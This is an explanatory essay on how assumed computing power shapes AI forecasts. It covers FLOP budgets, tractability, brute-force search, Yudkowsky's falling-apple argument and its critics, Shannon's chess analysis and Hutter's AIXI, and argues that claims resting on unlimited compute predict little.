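# Limits on assumed computing power in AI forecasts and scenarios

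## Computing power, and what makes a task feasible

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. Most forecasts about artificial intelligence assume, explicitly or not, that by a certain year somebody will be able to train a model of a certain size, run a certain number of copies of it, or search a certain number of possibilities. This assumption matters because many problems have an easily described method that would certainly work if it didn't require so much calculation, such as trying every password or every proof up to a million lines. Assuming enough computing power to run such a method more or less assumes the result. Some people therefore propose that forecasters' claims about what AI could do should stay within realistic energy, hardware and algorithms. Judging that rule requires distinguishing a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

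### Counting operations

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI models, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

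Training compute is the total computation used to create a model. For a standard dense large language model, it is roughly 6 × P × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover duties under the EU's AI Act, include the example of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the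 company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Definitions of total training compute differ. If a company trains a model on text generated by other models and keeps that text private, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including discarded samples. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation for such text if it can be reused. Neither count includes failed experiments or exploratory research. A published figure for training compute therefore covers only what it takes to train a model once the method is known, and a forecast about someone who has yet to find the method should allow for more.

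Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. As a rule of thumb, a model uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (word fragment) it produces, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a 405-billion-parameter model. This is tiny compared with the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model, but it adds up, and after some 50 trillion tokens inference has used as much computation as training. Anyone claiming that AI "could" do some job should specify whether they mean training or inference compute, because a job may require little computation from a trained model but be infeasible for anyone who must first train one.

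Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the computation needed for a fixed result. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, uses the closely related term "software progress", partly because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Estimates of the pace run to severalfold a year, with very wide error bars. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. If new methods reach last year's result with a tenth of the computation, then 10^25 FLOP today is worth 10^26 FLOP last year. The single multiplier is a simplification, since some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

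### Budget against requirement

A task is feasible for an actor at a given date only if the actor's compute budget is at least as large as the task's compute requirement. The budget is the computation available to the actor by that date, and the requirement is the computation the task needs with the best method known at the time.

The European Commission calculates total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive or for earlier steps to finish. They say that a leading training run lasts two to four months, and they cite the prevailing view that no run is likely to exceed a year.

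Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Running for ninety days at 40 per cent of peak, those chips would supply about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The project needs 4 × 10^25, so it passes the feasibility test with little to spare. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take nearly five years.

Chip counts hide the physical inputs, and for looking further ahead it helps to rewrite the budget in terms of electricity:

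compute budget = power × energy efficiency × share of capacity in use × running time

Power is measured in watts, or joules per second, and energy efficiency is the number of operations the hardware performs per joule. Suppose that an H100, with its portion of the cooling and networking, draws roughly one kilowatt. A site with a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can then run a million of them, with a peak of 10^21 FLOP/s and an efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule. If the owner gives half the chips to one training run, and the run reaches 40 per cent of peak speed, the share in use is 0.2. Over ninety days, the budget is about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. This budget is the product of power, efficiency, share in use and time, so a scenario with a thousand times as much needs a combined thousandfold increase in those four factors, and its author should be able to say where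 that increase comes from.

People often overlook what share of its computing power an actor can devote to one task. The total it owns is only an upper bound, and often far more than is available. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the analyst Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to answer its users and run experiments.

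A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress either by lowering the computation a task requires or by raising the budget, counted as effective compute. Doing both counts the same improvement twice. Enough computation is necessary for a task to be feasible, but not sufficient. A project may still lack training data or memory, or require a series of steps that must happen one after another, which extra chips cannot shorten.

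In AI forecasts, the compute requirement is also harder to estimate than the compute budget. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the question of future machine ability into how much compute will exist at what time and how compute will translate into capabilities. They regard the first part as more tractable, since growth in computing has been fairly steady for a decade or longer, and the second as hard to answer. One can calculate exactly how much compute a given method needs to break a code, but nobody has a formula for "an AI that does the work of a good scientist", so that requirement is an estimate that relies heavily on judgement. This makes the rule about realistic limits hard to apply, because even a carefully worked-out budget excludes nothing until there is a requirement to compare it with.

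### What "possible" can mean

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "possible", which covers at least three different claims. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A problem is computable if some program solves it in a finite time, however long that is. It is tractable if a program can solve it with a realistic amount of computing power.

An oracle that tells you whether any given program will eventually stop is logically possible, in that it can be described consistently and every such question has a definite answer. But it is not computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer the question correctly in all cases, and his proof holds however fast the computer is. Testing a circuit with 309 on/off inputs by trying every combination is computable, but it takes about 10^93 tests, so it is not tractable. Unlike logical possibility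 and computability, tractability depends on who is attempting the task, and it changes over time as budgets grow and methods improve.

Whether a problem is tractable depends heavily on how the work grows with the size of the input. Under polynomial growth, the work rises as a fixed power of the size. If it rises as the cube, doubling the input makes the job eight times longer. Under exponential growth, each unit added to the input multiplies the work by a fixed factor, such as two. A thousandfold increase in computing power lets a cubic method handle inputs ten times as large. If the work doubles with each added unit, the same increase raises the manageable input size by only ten units, for example from 64 to 74.

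The growth category alone does not determine whether a task is feasible, as a recent result shows. The problem 3SAT asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so as to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all the settings takes 2^n trials. For a quarter of a century, many computer scientists worked on the assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for 3SAT must take a number of steps exponential in n. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new running time is slightly below exponential and still very far from polynomial. The more famous assumption that no polynomial method exists, P ≠ NP, has not been refuted.

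In theory this is a large improvement. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how big a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the older ones. In a favourable case, and after some tuning, the problem needed about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3SAT in general, no method in the family that Majdoddin analysed can overtake the older ones below about 2^6000 variables. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people", according to an interview in The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis all along, thought in the same interview that the result opens the way to much more efficient computing in many settings. They may both be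 right, because the result changes what researchers may hope to find but, for now, doesn't change the computing power that anyone needs in practice.

### Searching for a key

Encryption gives the clearest example of a computing requirement because we can count it. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros. Brute-force search means trying every key until one unscrambles the message, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys. The gigawatt site described earlier performs 10^21 operations a second, so it could test 10^21 keys a second under the very generous assumption that each test takes one operation and the site never idles.

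| Key length n (bits) | n^3, for comparison | Number of keys, 2^n | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 262,144 | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 0.02 seconds |
| 128 | 2.1 million | 3.4 × 10^38 | about ten billion years |
| 256 | 16.8 million | 1.2 × 10^77 | about 4 × 10^48 years |

(On average the right key turns up halfway through, which changes nothing here.)

People have done the smaller searches. Volunteers who lent their computers' spare time to the network distributed.net found a 56-bit key in 1997 after 250 days and a 64-bit key in July 2002 after 1,757 days, according to the network's page on *Project RC5*. The second search had 256 times as many possible keys but took only seven times as long, so the volunteers' combined speed must have risen at least thirtyfold. In that search they tried about 1.6 × 10^19 keys, some 85 per cent of the total. eWeek's *Distributed.Net Team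 Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64* equates their computing power to roughly 46,000 fast home computers of the day. Those figures imply hundreds of processor cycles for each key. If the imaginary machine also needed hundreds of steps per key, the 64-bit search would take some seconds instead of a fiftieth of a second, and the 128-bit search would take trillions of years instead of billions.

A 64-bit search was feasible for hobbyists more than twenty years ago, but a 128-bit search is infeasible even for a machine ten billion times faster than theirs, which would need about ten billion years. A million such machines would still need about ten thousand years and, at a kilowatt per chip, would draw hundreds of times the electricity the world now generates. The physical limits on computing are higher still. These times are for brute force, and the task requires them only as long as nobody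 knows a better method. A mathematical flaw in a particular cipher could reduce them by any amount. Anyone who calls a 128-bit key secure is therefore making a claim about algorithms as well as hardware.

With unlimited computing power, both searches would finish at once, so the code that volunteers broke in 2002 would be no easier to break than one that would otherwise take longer than the sun will last. The assumption therefore removes the distinction between computable and tractable problems. Some problems would remain uncomputable, since a finite machine of any size still cannot decide in every case whether a program will stop, but that limit seldom matters to a forecast.

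The norm examined here is that a forecast should call a task feasible only if realistic energy, hardware and algorithms could meet its compute requirement by the date in question. Its strongest advocates argue that a claim resting on unlimited computing power is empty, because almost any computational goal follows from the same premise. Others defend the assumption as a useful idealisation that helps researchers understand a problem before asking how much computing power a solution would need. A third group assumes finite computing power, and holds that forecasters can estimate how much will be available and how much tasks will require well enough to predict when AI will be able to do them.

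## Why unlimited computing power makes almost anything look possible

Someone who says that an AI "could" prove a theorem or deduce a law of nature may have a particular machine in mind, or no machine at all. The objection to unlimited computing power is that a claim with no machine behind it predicts nothing. It goes in six steps:

1. If a goal amounts to finding an item in a finite list, and a program can check whether any given item is the right one, then trying every item will achieve the goal.
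2. With no bound on computation, such a search always finishes, however long the list.
3. Most goals in AI forecasts fit this description, whether they are modest or absurd.
4. So, given unlimited computation, "this could be computed" is true of nearly all of them.
5. A statement that is equally true of modest and absurd goals gives no reason to expect any of them to come about.
6. Whatever a forecast tells us about feasibility must therefore come from its bound on computation. Without the bound, it tells us nothing.

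The first two steps are close to definitions. The third is a claim about what people actually forecast, so it needs examples. Chess, go and backgammon become trivial with infinite computation, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI*. A program can follow every possible line of play to the end. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation, also becomes trivial. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) describes the brute-force method, a table with a suitable reply to everything that anyone might have typed so far. If the conversation uses 30 symbols and runs to 1,000 characters, the table needs about 10^1477 entries. Looking up an entry takes hardly any time, but memory runs out, so a forecaster who limited only the number of operations would miss the problem.

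Even finding mathematical proofs looks possible if computing power is unlimited. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, recounts a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by generating all 2^n strings of n binary symbols and checking whether any of them is a valid proof. It was therefore already true in 1956 that machines could in principle find any proof of a thousand symbols, or of a million. But for n = 1,000 there are about 10^301 strings, and the imaginary gigawatt site of the previous section, testing 10^21 a second, would need more than 10^272 years. Gödel asked how the running time grows with n. He wrote that if it grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no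 questions. Aaronson thinks this case is typical, since almost every problem that people want to solve is computable and the question is which ones are feasible.

The fifth step is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds that the goal is feasible, after hearing the claim = odds before × P(claim is true if the goal is feasible) / P(claim is true if the goal is infeasible)

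The claim that unlimited computing power would achieve a goal is almost certainly true whether or not the goal is feasible in practice, so it barely changes the odds that the goal is feasible. A claim that 10^27 FLOP would be enough is more informative because, if true, it rules out most of the ways in which the goal might be infeasible.

### General relativity from a falling apple

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral about superintelligent AI. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Over about a month and a half, the flickering transmits a picture of 4,194,304 bits, and ten years later another picture arrives. From the first few pictures, physicists work out the geometry of the senders' universe and much of its dynamics. The humans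 in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

To show how much information a few frames might contain, Yudkowsky asks the reader to "imagine that you have infinite computing power" and to simulate every universe with simple physics, looking for those that would produce the observed data. The formal version of this is Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that weighs every possible program. The weight it gives to a sequence of data x is

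M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x

where the length is in bits and the programs receive random bits as input. Short programs count for more than long ones, and a program drops out as soon as its output conflicts with the data. The method learns very fast. If the data come from a computable process, and someone who knew the process would make E wrong predictions, Solomonoff induction makes at most about E plus a multiple of √E, according to Leike and Hutter.

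Yudkowsky offers the infinite computer as an upper limit, not as a prediction that anybody will own one. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data efficiently. He objects to people who hear that there is a limit and assume it must be a modest one, since even a supernova's power is limited. That seems right, but the sentence about the webcam describes what a machine *would* do and gives no limit on the machine's computation. A reader who accepts that sentence because of the infinite computer has mistaken an upper limit for a forecast.

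Yudkowsky supports the sentence by saying that our universe's physics is not very complicated, but a short law can still take a lot of computation to find. One participant in the later debate recalls Yudkowsky putting the laws of physics at about 500 bits. There are 3 × 10^150 programs of that length. At one operation each, the gigawatt site would need about 10^122 years to go through them, and each program might have to run for the whole history of a universe.

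Nobody found relativity by blind search, and Yudkowsky has a better argument than the infinite computer. Mathematicians invented the geometry that relativity needs before Einstein needed it, and Yudkowsky thinks our civilisation would also come up with the hypothesis if it had ten years for each frame. This sets a limit of sorts, in years of human thought, and one can argue about whether it would be enough.

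*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, is mostly about evidence. titotal grants that two frames might reveal solid objects in three dimensions and that a third might suggest acceleration. After that, the returns diminish quickly because each new frame mostly repeats the earlier ones. You would learn nothing from a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, however many bits it recorded.

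The webcam footage lacks the particular bits that would favour Newton's theory of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Newton's theory implies that two falling apples attract each other, but titotal estimates that the force between two apples half a metre apart is about 2 × 10^-12 newtons, ten billion times weaker than a gentle breeze. The webcam shows only two objects moving in the same direction, with no visible attraction between them. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same thing. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI must suppose that an enormous mass lies out of view. The evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's was even subtler, including a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that doesn't simulate relativity.

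One of several commenters who defended Yudkowsky argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory once you know the mathematics, so an ideal reasoner would keep considering both. titotal answered that Newton's equations take fewer symbols and are far easier to compute. The commenter replied that titotal had confused ranking theories by the length of their description with ranking them by the computation needed to run them. With infinite computing power, only length matters, so a theory with a short description ranks highly even if it is almost impossible to simulate. A machine with finite computing power also has to take the amount of computation into account, and may never get as far as testing that theory.

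Another commenter suggested assuming that the AI has "disgusting amounts of compute", enough for a very good approximation of Solomonoff induction. Someone asked whether this was the same as to "assume that it can do argmax as fast as needed for this scenario", where argmax means picking the best of all the options. That question contains nearly the whole objection, because "as fast as needed" amounts to an unlimited computing budget. Phrases like "sufficiently advanced" make the same assumption.

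titotal has since made the point about computing time directly. Talk of Solomonoff induction, on this view, sweeps under the rug the fact that computing time is finite, and tiny compared with what many exact methods require. titotal's main example is a calculation in materials science, where physicists know the governing equation and still can't solve it exactly. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't mean that you can work out their consequences, so even an AI that had simply read about relativity would face this second problem.

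### Processing power and growth curves

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar complaint in a 2008 collection of comments on the technological singularity in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The singularity is a supposed future point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave humans far behind. "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems," Pinker wrote. Walsh quotes the remark in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, alongside an example adapted from the novelist Vernor Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

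Speed helps a machine that already has a method that would work given enough time. For example, a program that searches the whole game tree can't beat anyone at chess on today's computers, but it would play perfectly if they were fast enough. The dog has no such method, so speed doesn't help it in the same way. With unlimited computing power, brute force would nearly always work, so processing power really would be something like pixie dust. Pinker's remark holds in the real world because computing power is limited and somebody has to find a better method.

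Arguments for a singularity seldom assume an infinite computer outright, but the growth rate they assume can have the same effect. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) points to a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. For comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's curve can predict almost any achievement by month 18, so the evidence for those predictions can be no stronger than the evidence for the curve.

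Thorstad thinks that case is weak, partly because good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person would have designed. Thorstad replies that the Turing example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, so it can't show that the proportion would hold through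 many rounds of self-improvement.

Another of Thorstad's arguments seems less secure because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in performance. But chess and go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh, also a sceptic about the singularity, makes the general point that exponential growth in intelligence is linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

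Thorstad argues that people who predict explosive growth need strong evidence for it, because the prediction is implausible on its face, and that they haven't yet produced such evidence. Thorstad acknowledges that these arguments don't show that explosive growth is physically impossible.

### What unlimited computation still cannot do

The fourth step of the argument is limited to "nearly all" because there are some questions that no computer can answer, whatever its size. The standard example is the halting problem, which Turing proved uncomputable, and a version of the proof is short. If a program H could always tell whether a given program will stop on a given input, a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H's answer is yes and stops if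 the answer is no. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so H can't exist.

The proof assumes a machine that answers after finitely many steps. A machine that could complete infinitely many steps might run the program forever and then look at the result, but it could not answer the same question about machines of its own kind. One can imagine a stronger machine that could, then a still stronger one, and so on, in a series that logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy.

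Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for learning that no computer can carry out exactly. A finite computer can produce a series of predictions that approach the ideal ones, but it can't tell how close it has come. AIXI, an ideal agent that combines a form of Solomonoff induction with exhaustive planning, can't even be approached in this way in its usual definition, partly because the agent has no reliable way to find out whether two actions are exactly equally good. Leike and Hutter show that this difficulty goes away if the agent settles for an action that is almost the best and its designers define long-term value slightly differently. The computing power in Yudkowsky's thought experiment therefore has to be literally infinite, because even a galaxy-sized computer could only approximate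 the ideal.

Forecasters rarely run into this limit because practical questions nearly always have a deadline. For example, whether a program stops within 10^30 steps is computable, because you can run it for that many steps and check.

Missing information matters much more often. Suppose the sender of a coded message shifts each letter by a secret random amount and never uses the same key twice. Trying every key produces every possible message of that length, including "attack at dawn" and "defend at dusk", and nothing in the coded text favours one over the other. The previous section's key searches worked because a wrong key produces gibberish, so the searcher can recognise the right one. Here the list of keys is still finite, but the searcher has no test for the right one, so the first step of the argument fails. titotal gives a more everyday example, in which an AI has one attempt to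 guess a user's password from a week of conversation. The password is the name of the user's first cat, and a stranger chose that name.

Yudkowsky accepts this limit. He notes that a bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that a bit with no correlation to a quantity gives no information about it. By the first rule, thirty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion equally likely ones, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. He and titotal therefore disagree about how many of those bits are relevant to the question. Extra computing power can't change that number, but a better experiment could. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

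### What a missing bound proves

The objection removes a reason to believe a claim without giving a reason to think it false. For example, "A computer could find a 64-bit key, given unlimited computing power" is an empty argument, but its conclusion is true, since volunteers found one in 2002.

Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake and conclude that a goal is hopeless because the exact or brute-force method is. No one will ever build the table with 10^1477 entries, for example, but people and language models hold conversations without it. Showing that one method needs too much computing power rules out only that method. Walsh concedes that many of the classic hardness results concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of shortcuts that do well on the cases people meet. He adds that the shortcuts have limits too, which is surely true but doesn't tell us where the limits are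 for any particular task.

The remaining dispute is over who has the burden of proof. Some of titotal's critics reason like computer security engineers, who assume that an attacker may find a route nobody has thought of. They say that if an analysis shows one route is intractable, a cleverer machine will take another. titotal answers that some tasks really are impossible, and that "it would think of something" can defend any claim. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. An engineer designing a lock should worry about undiscovered methods, but a forecaster who gives a probability that the lock will fail by 2030 has to estimate how likely such a discovery is, and assuming unlimited computing power doesn't help with that.

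The objection doesn't apply to a forecast that states its limit on computing power. For example, someone may predict that a company will train a model with 10^27 FLOP at a one-gigawatt site in ninety days, and that the model will be able to do a certain job. This forecast will be wrong if the site gets less power than planned or the job needs ten times as much computation, but it still makes a definite claim, and anyone who doubts it can say which number they doubt.

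The objection also doesn't apply to claims that something is impossible. If a goal can't be reached even with unlimited computing power, then no real machine can reach it, and we don't need to forecast chips or electricity to know that. titotal's argument about the apple is an example. If three frames of video don't contain the evidence for general relativity, a faster computer can't find it in them.

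## When it is legitimate to assume unlimited computing power

Some researchers assume unlimited computing power even though they know nobody will ever have it. In this practice, which they call unbounded analysis, they work out what a program would do on an impossibly large computer. It is common in theoretical work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their designers intend. Its defenders argue that if you can't describe a method that would work with infinite computing power, you certainly don't have one that works with less, and you are probably confused about what the work consists of. They want to clear up that confusion before considering running times.

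### How chess went from impossible to expensive

The defenders' main example is chess. In 1769 Baron von Kempelen built a figure in Turkish dress, seated at a box of machinery, that seemed to play chess by itself. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and published an essay about it in April 1836, according to the website History of Information. The essay, "Maelzel's Chess-Player" (*The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*), correctly concludes that a person was hiding in the box.

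Poe had noticed clues such as the irregular timing of the moves, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating machine was possible because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess the opponent can choose any move he likes. Poe thought the matter "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

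He had noticed a real difficulty, since the possibilities multiply with every move and a machine that follows one fixed sequence can't handle them. He lacked the idea of a machine that has an answer ready for each possible reply. Such a machine needs conditional branching, in which one result determines the next step. According to History of Information, Babbage later designed this feature into another machine, the Analytical Engine.

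Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), written after Alan Turing and others had worked out what computing machines can do, gives a method for perfect play. The player lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The player then works backwards from the final positions, choosing the move with the best result at each of their own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the move that is worst for them. Working back to the current position gives the best move.

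In the same paper Shannon estimated how long this would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs of moves give 10^120. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though these figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. Hsu's lecture slides on the paper, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (2025), put modern hardware at about 10^8 times faster, which makes almost no difference. Even the imaginary gigawatt site from the earlier sections would take about 3 × 10^91 years if it examined one line of play per operation.

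Shannon therefore looked for a way to play well rather than perfectly. The program looks only a few moves ahead and scores each position, for example by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracting the other side's total. It then works backwards from the scores to choose a move. Looking three moves ahead for each side still means evaluating about 10^9 positions, which takes more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond per position, and Shannon expected the program to play weakly. A better program would follow only the promising lines. In an experiment that Shannon cites, a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

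The practical method used the same tree of moves and backward reasoning as the impractical one. Shannon had to add the scoring and the selection of promising lines, and later programmers added other techniques, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* cites a description of the best algorithm of Shannon's time as "aimless". IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

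If a method fails with unlimited computing power, it will also fail with less, but a method that works with unlimited power may be useless on every machine that anyone will build. Exhaustive search would play perfect chess with unlimited power, but in 1950 you could not have used that fact to predict when a computer would beat the world champion, or whether one ever would.

Poe couldn't think of a method for a machine to play chess, and wrongly took this as proof that there wasn't one. He also argued that the chess-playing figure must have a person inside because it sometimes lost. He wrote that once an inventor had found how to make a machine win one game, making it win every game would be no harder in principle. Shannon calls this a non sequitur. Exhaustive search does apply the same principle to easy and hard positions, but the hard ones require vastly more computation. In 1914 Torres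 y Quevedo built a machine that could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, while exhaustive search from the opening position is still infeasible.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not AI in general, because problems such as driving a car or surviving in the wild are hard even to define precisely. Most of what people want from AI lacks the exact definition of success that the rules of chess provide. One step of the objection in the previous section was that most goals amount to finding an item in a finite list that a program can check. Hutter's argument is a good reply to that step, because for many goals nobody has written the checking program.

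Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI, which he introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a report from 2000, is an attempt to supply the missing definition for intelligence in general. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, then receives an observation and a number called the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some future date. It doesn't know what environment it is in, and assumes only that some computable process generates it. Its rule is:

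next action = first action of the plan p that gives the largest Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

The sum covers every program q that could be the environment, meaning every program that would have produced the agent's observations so far, given its actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in Solomonoff induction. V(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would collect from now on if q were the environment. A plan specifies what to do after any possible observation.

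Suppose only two programs fit the agent's history, one 10 bits long and one 13 bits long, so that the first has eight times the weight of the second. Plan A would earn a reward of 5 under the first program and nothing under the second, for a score of 8 × 5 = 40. Plan B would earn 4 under the first and 20 under the second, for a score of 8 × 4 + 20 = 52. AIXI therefore takes the first action of plan B. It repeats the calculation after the next observation, which may rule out one of the programs.

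Infinitely many programs fit any history, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to tell which ones do. Therefore, no computer can run AIXI. Hutter believed in 2003 that a computer could at least approach AIXI's choices, but he and Leike later found that this is impossible under the usual definition, as described in the previous section.

A version called AIXItl is computable. It considers only agent programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per turn. Each program proposes an action together with an estimate of the reward that will follow, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep out programs that exaggerate, it admits only those that come with a proof, at most P bits long, that they never overestimate. It finds these proofs by generating every string of P bits and checking each one. Apart from constant factors, the cost is:

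- time to set up = P² × 2^P
- time for each action = t × 2^l

If l is 100 bits, which is enough for about twelve characters of text, there are 1.3 × 10^30 programs to run. Even if each took only one operation, the gigawatt site would need 40 years per action, or 41,000 years with ten more bits. The setup takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. This result doesn't cover programs that act well but have no such proof.

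Hutter argues that a formal theory that no computer can implement can still be a great step towards solving a problem. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls AIXItl completely infeasible but values it as a way of thinking about practical algorithms. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) treats AIXI as a model for discussing the limits of AI. This use seems the best supported, because proofs of impossibility also apply to real machines.

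One of Hutter's examples has two possible worlds. In one, the agent's first choice between two actions decides whether it gets a reward on every later turn or never gets one. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent has no information about which world it is in, so either choice leaves it with no reward in one of the worlds, and more computing power doesn't help. Similarly, an agent facing a lock with a million equally plausible combinations may have to fail 999,999 times, however fast it thinks.

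AIXI has a weaker record than Shannon's search tree as a guide to building things. Hutter thought it would almost certainly be very hard to remove the factor of 2^l without losing generality, and today's leading AI models are neural networks that nobody derived by scaling down AIXItl. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, although nobody first wrote down a complete mathematical definition of good driving. These examples don't contradict the defenders' logic, since a program that works on a real computer would also work on an infinite one, which makes any practical solution an unbounded solution too. But they do count against the advice to look for the unbounded solution first, because people sometimes find a practical method by experiment and understand it later or not at all.

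### What the idealisation can hide

Defenders of unbounded analysis admit that it has pitfalls, most obviously that nobody can run the code, so some mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose a philosopher describes a chess program that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". Anyone who tried to write this program would soon get stuck, because nobody has defined ideal goodness. On paper, a Greek letter can stand in for the missing definition, so the gap is easy to miss. The defenders' remedy is to ask whether you could write the whole program if you had unlimited computing power, and they think a careful person can answer this at a whiteboard.

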